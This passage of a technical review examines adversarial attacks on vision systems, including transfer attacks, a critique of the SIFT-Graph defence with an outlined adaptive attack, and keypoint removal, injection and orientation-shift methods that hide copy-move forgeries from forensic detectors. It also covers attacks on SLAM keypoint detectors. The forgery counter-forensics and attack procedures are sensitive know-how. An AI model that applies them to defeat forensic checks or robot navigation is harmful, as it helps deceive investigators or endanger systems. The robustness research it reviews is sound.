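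| RFLA | reflected light | 25% | 16% |
| Copy/Paste | patch | 21% | 14% |
| TPA | patch | 15% | 10% |

Printing reduces RFCoA's success rate by about a fifth and CleanSheet's by about half. This fits the idea that robust features survive both a change of network and the effects of a camera. But RFCoA does much worse on networks that differ more from the surrogates. Its success rate on a vision transformer is only 18%, even with digital images. At an angle of 45 degrees, its average success rate across the nine networks falls to 22%.

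The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robust features, because the other attacks alter images in quite different ways. It also leaves out digital transfer attacks such as BSR and CFM. A better control would run RFCoA with features not selected for surviving noise.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, offer a mathematical reason why an ordinary attack might miss robust features. A typical targeted attack minimises

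−log p(y | x + δ) + λ‖δ‖,

where p is the surrogate's probability for the wrong label y. The second term penalises large perturbations. Minimising it is equivalent to assuming that a perturbation's probability is proportional to exp(−λ‖δ‖), which depends only on its size. A patch of noise and a realistic patch of fur are equally acceptable if they are equally large. The surrogate alone decides between them, so the perturbation transfers only if the other network responds to the same thing.

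TRAIL replaces this assumption with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which it adjusts for each picture so that the changes tend to resemble patterns in real photographs. Xue and colleagues report that its attacks transfer much better than those of existing methods. The idea comes from theoretical work that attributes transfer to a "dense mixture" of robust features, where "dense" refers to the number of features, not pixels. A single bright pixel overlaps slightly with a great many patterns, so sparse attacks could still transfer under this theory, but keypoints have no special role in it.

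### What each account predicts for keypoints

If attacks transfer because of fragile features, placing perturbations at keypoints shouldn't help much. SIFT discards low-contrast points, whereas fragile features can be faint patterns spread over an area that looks plain to a person. There is no obvious reason for them to cluster around the points SIFT keeps. An attacker would then do better to follow the gradient of a surrogate trained on similar data.

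If attacks transfer by changing robust features, perturbations at keypoints have a better chance of fooling other networks. Wang, Chou and colleagues show a picture of a black swan in which added noise moves a network's attention from the texture of the feathers to the neck, head and beak. The red beak contrasts strongly with the dark feathers, so SIFT would probably find keypoints there. But a few white pixels would leave the beak recognisable, with its shape and most of its colour intact, so recolouring a larger area should work better.

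Lin, Lou and colleagues give an example in which both the original object and the one the network mistakes it for matter. Their attack made VGG-16 label a candle as toilet tissue. Part of the perturbation, which they call obscuring noise, covered the wick, the most important region for recognising the candle. The rest, which they call leading noise, lay within the shape of a roll of toilet tissue. A keypoint might well mark the wick, but SIFT can't mark parts of a roll that isn't in the original image.

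### Same pixels, different features

A stable location also doesn't determine which feature the attacker changes there. Suppose a keypoint lies on a square of four pixels, and the change in each network's loss is a weighted sum of the changes to those pixels. Row by row from the top left, the surrogate's weights are 4, −2, −2 and 4, and the target's are 4, 4, −2 and −2. Both networks respond to the square's overall brightness, but the surrogate also responds strongly to a checkerboard pattern, and the target to a difference between the top and bottom rows.

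The attacker can make each pixel brighter or darker by ε.

| Change to the four pixels | Rise in surrogate's loss | Rise in target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard (+, −, −, +) | 12ε | 0 |
| All brighter (+, +, +, +) | 4ε | 4ε |

An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient will choose the checkerboard, which is three times as effective on the surrogate as brightening all four pixels but has no effect on the target. Brightening all four pixels works equally well on both networks. Both rows use the same position, number of pixels and size of change per pixel, so only the pattern can explain the difference. The networks share a feature that an attacker can use, even though the cosine between their gradients is only 0.1.

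SIFT would help the attacker find these four pixels again after the picture was resized or rotated, but it wouldn't help the attacker choose a row of the table. The descriptor, which the SIFT-guided attack doesn't use, wouldn't help either, because it describes what is already in the picture, not what a network responds to. The link between local invariance and transfer also suggests that exact position isn't essential.

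An experiment could separate the effect of position from the effect of pattern by varying both. The experimenter would apply several patterns of equal size and strength, such as a checkerboard, a plain patch and a piece of another object, at keypoints and at other places on the same object. If keypoints matter for transfer, every pattern should fool unseen networks more often at keypoints than elsewhere. If the pattern matters more, success rates should vary more between patterns than between positions.

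## Do hand-crafted features resist the perturbations that fool networks?

SIFT finds and describes keypoints by fixed rules, so an attacker who perturbs an image to fool a network has no particular reason to disturb them. If the keypoints and their descriptors barely change under such an attack, they still mark positions reliably, and a classifier could use them as a defence. If they change a lot, SIFT's invariance to resizing and rotation doesn't extend to adversarial perturbations. In one set of experiments, adding SIFT features to a network made a standard attack less effective, but the attack may not have targeted those features. Attackers who do target SIFT can remove most of its keypoints or most of its matches.

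### How far a perturbation can push a keypoint

A keypoint's response has to reach Lowe's threshold of 0.03. The response is approximately a weighted sum of pixel values, so we can calculate the most that a perturbation can change it. For a pale spot on a darker background and an L∞ budget of ε, the most damaging perturbation darkens every pixel within about 1.6 blur widths of the spot's centre by ε and brightens every pixel further out by ε. This lowers the response by about 0.34ε, whatever the size of the spot.

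| Budget ε | Largest change in response | Typical change from random signs (blur width 1.6 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0056 (1.4 brightness levels) | 0.0019 | 0.0003 |
| 8/255 | 0.011 | 0.0016 |
| 16/255 | 0.021 | 0.0032 |

With the common budget of 16/255, an attacker can therefore erase any single keypoint with a response below about 0.051. Erasing neighbouring keypoints may require opposite changes to the same pixels, so the attacker may not be able to erase them all at once.

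In the table, the deliberate change is nearly seven times as strong as the random one, and for a keypoint with a blur width of 8 pixels it is about 33 times as strong. A detector can therefore look very stable under random noise and still be easy to disturb on purpose. A perturbation aimed at a network should have an effect between those of the random and deliberate changes, depending on how well its pattern happens to line up with the keypoints.

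### Adding keypoints to a classifier

*SIFT-Graph* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence built on the assumption that keypoints are stable. The model combines an ordinary network, either a vision transformer (ViT) or ResNet-50, with a second branch that runs SIFT on a greyscale copy of the image. This branch represents each keypoint by 133 numbers (a 128-number descriptor, two coordinates, orientation, response and size) and links it to its five nearest neighbours to form a graph. A graph attention network updates each keypoint's numbers five times, each time using a weighted average of its neighbours' numbers, then pools the results into 128 numbers. The model joins these to 128 numbers from the ordinary network, and a small classifier picks the label.

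The attack was white-box PGD. The table gives the accuracy of the ViT alone and with the SIFT branch. The brightness levels are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| ε | Brightness levels | CIFAR-10: ViT | CIFAR-10: with SIFT | CIFAR-100: ViT | CIFAR-100: with SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.88% | 96.79% | 89.85% | 84.71% |
| 0.0010 | 0.3 | 48.40% | 60.64% | 34.70% | 29.32% |
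| 0.0018 | 0.5 | 33.60% | 57.37% | 28.25% | 26.39% |
| 0.0056 | 1.4 | 4.10% | 41.06% | 9.22% | 15.19% |
| 0.0100 | 2.6 | 0.80% | 24.58% | 2.72% | 8.81% |
| 0.0316 | 8.1 | 0.00% | 2.78% | 0.07% | 1.54% |

On CIFAR-10, the SIFT branch raises accuracy at every perturbation budget. The increase is tenfold at ε = 0.0056, but that budget is less than one and a half brightness levels. At ε = 0.0316, or about 8 levels, the defended model classifies only 2.78% of images correctly, which is worse than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

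The SIFT branch lowers the ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the two smallest budgets, which contradicts He and colleagues' claim that it consistently improves robustness across all datasets and budgets. It also lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images by five percentage points. The gains are smaller with ResNet-50. At ε = 0.0056, accuracy rises from 1.25% to 9.79% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.64% to 2.42% on CIFAR-100.

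The keypoints may not account for all of the improvement. The baselines were existing trained networks, whereas the combined models had a new classifier and some extra training. A fairer baseline would use the same classifier and training but build the graph from random positions. CIFAR images are also only 32 by 32 pixels. At the density Lowe reports, an image that small has about eight keypoints, so if SIFT runs at that size, linking each keypoint to its five nearest neighbours connects it to most of the others.

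The evidence that the descriptors are stable is weak too. He and colleagues illustrate it with keypoints under Gaussian noise, not under PGD. They also state that a perturbation changes a descriptor much less than it changes the image, measuring both by Euclidean length. This comparison means little, because it would hold even if the attack turned the descriptor into a completely different one. Lowe's descriptors have unit length and no negative values, so two of them can never be more than 1.41 apart, while changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 moves the image by 12.2.

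### Gradient masking

In SIFT-Graph, a pixel affects the loss both through the ordinary network and through SIFT. Standard SIFT code, such as OpenCV's, returns keypoints without gradients. An attack that relies on automatic differentiation would then get its gradients only through the ordinary network and treat the keypoints as constants. He and colleagues explain that training gradients pass back through the ordinary network and the graph network, but they don't say whether PGD's gradients also pass through SIFT.

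If they don't, the defence may benefit from gradient masking, where an attack fails because its gradients are missing or misleading, even though a successful perturbation exists. Suppose each branch contributes 2 points to the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, and a well-aimed perturbation can reduce each contribution by 1 point per brightness level.

| Model | Branches under attack | Levels needed to change the label |
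|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network alone | network | 2 |
| Both branches | network only | 4 |
| Both branches | both | 2 |

The SIFT branch appears to double the model's robustness, even though it is as easy to fool as the network. In practice, the best perturbation for one branch may not be the best for the other, so the true figure could be between 2 and 4.

Accuracy that stays high however large the budget is a common symptom of gradient masking. SIFT-Graph doesn't show this symptom, since PGD reduces its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.07% at ε = 0.1. But this rules out only complete masking, because PGD can still use the gradient from the ordinary network, which is sufficient for the attack to succeed when the budget is large enough.

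An attacker can get gradients through much of SIFT. *Kornia* (2019) introduced a library of differentiable image-processing operations and demonstrated it with an attack on image matching. The attack starts with two pictures that don't match and a chosen homography, a mapping between two views of a flat surface. Gradient descent then alters the pictures until a matching program finds a fair number of matches that fit the homography. The attack used SIFT descriptors, but the keypoints came from another detector, which finds blobs using second derivatives. In the version described in *A survey on Kornia* (2020), the false matches passed RANSAC, a check that discards matches inconsistent with a single mapping.

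This works because Lowe's method divides each brightness gradient smoothly between neighbouring bins of the descriptor, so a slight change to a pixel changes the descriptor only slightly. Keeping or discarding a keypoint is an abrupt decision with no useful gradient, but an attacker can work around it.

The proper test of SIFT-Graph is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence. Each step could go as follows:

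1. Run SIFT on the current image and build the graph as usual.
2. Hold the keypoints' positions, sizes and links fixed, and recompute their descriptors with differentiable code.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss through both branches and take a PGD step.
4. Run the original model on the new image to see whether the label has changed.

Two easier checks need no gradients through SIFT. The first is to compute perturbations on the plain ViT and apply them to the defended model. If they fooled it more often than PGD did, PGD would be missing successful perturbations. The second is to search for perturbations using only the model's scores, as Sparse-RS does. He and colleagues report none of these tests, although their review of earlier work mentions the criticism that defences of this kind offer "false security".

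The SIFT-Graph paper acknowledges that its method does less well against attacks that visibly alter an image's structure and texture. The SIFT-guided search makes changes of that sort at the places the graph depends on.

### Perturbations from a network, tested on gradient histograms

A classifier without gradients can still be fooled. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* that Hayes and Danezis had already fooled several such classifiers with an attack that used only their output scores. Hsain and colleagues instead computed perturbations on VGG16 and tested whether they transferred to classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), so no gradient had to pass through the hand-crafted features.

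HOG is closely related to the SIFT descriptor. It divides the whole picture into a regular grid of cells, adds up the brightness gradients in each cell by direction, and normalises the totals over blocks of neighbouring cells. It uses no keypoints, and its grid doesn't turn or shrink with the object. Because HOG adds up gradients so coarsely, it might filter out a fine adversarial pattern.

The images came from CIFAR-10 and were enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels. Four classifiers used the HOG features: a nearest-neighbour method that takes a vote among the three most similar stored images, a decision tree, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with straight boundaries, and a kernel SVM, which uses curved ones. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, FGSM reduced accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% in relative terms, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. FGSM reduced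 accuracy more than PGD did in all 32 combinations tested.

Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits high-level features of VGG16 that are lost in the conversion to HOG. But FGSM's advantage also appears when the target is another network. In the same study, FGSM transferred better than PGD from VGG16 to AlexNet, and in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it transferred better than its ten-step version from ResNet-50 to other networks.

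The accuracy figures have a more serious problem. The table shows one HOG setting. Cross-validation tests a classifier on images left out of its training.

| Classifier | Clean, cross-validated | Clean, as reported | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
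| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

The kernel SVM's reported clean accuracy is 74.3%, but it classifies only 33.4% of unseen images correctly. The main experiment probably tested the classifiers on their own training images, which would explain the gap. Hsain and colleagues write that they perturbed the full training set and fitted the classifiers to the full clean data. Their clean figures for VGG16 and AlexNet, 98% and 90%, also equal those networks' training accuracy rather than their test accuracy of 89% and 84%.

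A classifier can do well on its training images by memorising them. When the nearest-neighbour method classifies a clean training image, one of its three votes comes from a stored copy of that image, which has the right label. Perturbing the image breaks the exact match, so accuracy falls even if the method recognises the object as well as before. FGSM lowers the kernel SVM's accuracy to 31.0%, only slightly below its accuracy on unseen clean images, and under PGD it does better than on unseen clean images. Much of the SVM's apparent loss may therefore come from losing the benefit of memorisation rather than from a reduced ability to recognise objects.

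The linear SVM gives better evidence because it hardly memorises its training images, scoring 42.0% on them and 41.3% on unseen images. FGSM reduces the 42.0% to 27.4%, a relative loss of 35%. Over the seven HOG settings with this perturbation budget, the linear SVM's losses range from 25% to 41%, while AlexNet lost 14.4%. Perturbations computed on VGG16 therefore transfer to HOG features, and there is no sign that HOG protects a classifier. The published range, from 16.6% for nearest neighbours to 59.1% for the kernel SVM, is unreliable because both classifiers depend heavily on memorised training images.

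Memorisation also affects the study's one partial remedy, which is to normalise over blocks of three by three cells instead of single cells. This raised the share of clean accuracy that the kernel SVM kept under FGSM from 42% to 69%. The linear SVM's share rose only from 65% to 73%, and the decision tree's fell from 59% to 49%.

The size of the perturbations is also uncertain. Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between clean images and images perturbed with a budget of 8/255. Changes of at most 8 brightness levels can lower the similarity that far only in a nearly black image, with a root-mean-square brightness of about 14 out of 255. In an ordinary photograph, the similarity would stay above 0.99. Either the perturbations were larger than stated, or the calculation used something other than raw pixel values.

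### Removing SIFT keypoints

Forgers have a practical reason to attack SIFT itself. In a copy-move forgery, someone copies part of a photograph and pastes it elsewhere in the same photograph, perhaps to hide an object. Forensic programs can detect this by looking for matching SIFT descriptors within the image. Search engines for pirated pictures similarly use SIFT matches between images.

In 2009, Hsu, Lu and Pei proposed an attack that removes keypoints one at a time by adding a small patch at each. The patch makes the keypoint's peak in the difference of Gaussians equal to the next highest value nearby, so that neither stands out.

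*Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT* (Do, Kijak and colleagues, 2010) tested this attack on 1,000 pictures from a collection of 100,000. At the strongest setting, the attack deleted an average of 871 of a picture's 1,034 keypoints but created 605 new ones. The patch concentrates its change in a small area, which produces new peaks beside the old ones. The new keypoints were on average only 3.2 times the keypoint's size away from the old ones, so their descriptors covered much the same part of the picture. The search engine still matched every attacked picture to its original.

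The perturbations weren't small. Do and colleagues report an image quality that implies a root-mean-square change of about 6 brightness levels over the whole picture at the strongest setting, and much more around each keypoint. Most of the keypoints moved instead of disappearing. This supports the idea that SIFT is at least a roughly stable guide to position, although the attack was not designed to prevent new keypoints from forming.

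A later paper from the same group, *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems*, also used 100,000 images. It reports that an attacker can hide pictures from such a search engine by removing keypoints while deliberately creating others. The engine therefore withstood the first attack more because the attack was weak than because SIFT is secure.

### Covering up the removal

A richly textured area without keypoints looks suspicious, so a forger may want to put some back. Amerini, Barni and colleagues (2013), in *Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics*, first removed the keypoints in up to 40 rounds. The early rounds slightly blur the area around each keypoint, which lowers the keypoint's response. If a keypoint remains and there is a clear edge around it, later rounds add a small patch that pushes the response below the threshold with as little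 distortion as possible. Elsewhere, they blend in a similar-looking patch that contains no keypoint.

They then tried five ways of creating new keypoints, most of which sharpen detail or raise contrast. After each injection, they undid any change whose new keypoint matched the original at that place. Average injection rates ranged from about 11% to 27.9%. One picture went from 73 keypoints to none and then back up to 35. It had 12 matches with the original, but only one was correct.

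Amerini and colleagues also tested the procedure on two forged photographs, using a detector that needs four matches to report a forgery. In the photograph with a copied church window, no matches remained after removal or injection. In the one with a duplicated statue, two remained after removal and three after injection. The detector missed both forgeries. These examples show that the method can work, but two are too few to estimate how often it does.

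*Forensic Analysis of SIFT Keypoint Removal and Injection* (2014) describes three programs that detect the removal of keypoints to hide copying, rather than the copying itself. They search for textured areas where keypoints are missing or oddly distributed. According to the paper's abstract, they expose forgeries that escape SIFT-based detectors, even when the forger has injected new keypoints.

An attacker can avoid this by leaving the keypoints in place and changing their descriptors. SIFT rotates its sampling grid to match each keypoint's orientation, so a wrong orientation affects the whole descriptor. *SIFT Match Removal and Keypoint Preservation through Dominant Orientation Shift* (Caldelli, Amerini and Costanzo, 2015) replaces the area around a keypoint with a similar patch whose orientation differs by about 10 degrees. An earlier paper, *Enlarging hacker's toolbox*, attacked keypoint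 orientations to mislead image search.

On 130 pictures, replacing patches of 16 by 16 pixels left 80% to 83% of the keypoints in place but removed 90% to 97% of the matches. Caldelli and colleagues also attacked ten realistic forgeries, which had between 4 and 124 matches each. The larger patches left eight of them with fewer than four matches. The other two still had six each, which could be enough for a detector like the one in the church example.

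The change of orientation may not explain all the lost matches. Turning the grid by 10 degrees moves each sample by at most about two spacings, and Lowe designed the descriptor to tolerate shifts of up to four. The attack also replaces the image content that the descriptor summarises, which could remove many matches by itself. Replacing the same areas with patches that have the original orientation would separate the two effects.

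The position of a keypoint can survive an attack that ruins its descriptor. Such an attack would hardly affect the SIFT-guided search, which doesn't use descriptors. It could affect SIFT-Graph much more, because 128 of the 133 numbers SIFT-Graph uses for each keypoint come from the descriptor.

### Learned keypoint detectors

Many newer keypoint detectors are neural networks, which may be easier to disturb than SIFT. Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, attacked one such detector, GCNv2. It is part of a simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) system, which matches keypoints from one camera frame to the next so that a robot can build a map while tracking its own position.

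The perturbations came from running FGSM on an image classifier, Inception-ResNet-v2, rather than on GCNv2, and were added to every frame. For five indoor sequences, the table shows the share of frames in which the system could no longer work out the camera's position. The budgets correspond to about 13, 26 and 77 brightness levels.

| Sequence | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
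| 360 | 0.0% | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| floor | 14.0% | 14.7% | 26.8% | 45.2% |
| desk | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| desk2 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| room | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 39.1% |

Gkeka and colleagues think the failures occur because the perturbation scatters keypoints. In clean frames, the keypoints lie along the outlines of objects. The perturbation creates clusters of noise in flat areas, and the keypoints spread into them differently in each frame, which makes matches between frames unreliable. The desk sequence held up best, which they attribute to small camera movements and a scene full of objects.

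Ordinary noise might have the same effect, but there is no test with random noise of equal strength. Two findings fit this explanation. Perturbations from three classifiers gave very similar results, and a targeted attack did less damage when it used the same target label for every frame, which presumably made the noise more similar from frame to frame.

The results are also erratic. When Gkeka and colleagues perturbed only the areas around objects, the system lost 75.8% of the frames in the 360 sequence at ε = 0.15 but none at 0.30. A second system, DXSLAM, lost almost every frame at the higher values of ε, but it also lost 52% of the room sequence and 66% of the desk sequence without any attack. The mapping software behind GCNv2 comes from a system that normally uses ORB, a hand-crafted detector. Running the same perturbed frames through ORB would have compared hand-crafted and learned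 keypoints directly.

*Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor* (Pao, Lai and Lin, 2024) did include SIFT. Its attack targets SuperPoint, another learned detector. The attack places two patches in a scene, shaped so that one seen from the first viewpoint looks like the other seen from the second. A matching program then tends to pair points on one patch with points on the other and estimate the change of view incorrectly. The table shows how often the estimated change of view put a corner of the picture within three pixels of its true position.

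| Patches | SuperPoint | SIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 59% |
| Chessboard | 39% | 54% |
| Chessboard optimised against SuperPoint | 33% | 55% |

SIFT lost four or five percentage points and SuperPoint lost 12 to 18. This doesn't show that SIFT would resist an attack designed for it, because the optimisation used SuperPoint's gradients, and SuperPoint's early training used images similar to chessboards. The first optimised patch contained about 20% of SuperPoint's keypoints but only 2% of SIFT's, so it had far less influence on SIFT's matches.

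The plain chessboard was also more effective than patches optimised from other starting images, which lowered SuperPoint's score by three points at most. Making the chessboard requires no gradients or knowledge of the detector. Its corners look alike, so even a perfectly stable descriptor can match the wrong place.
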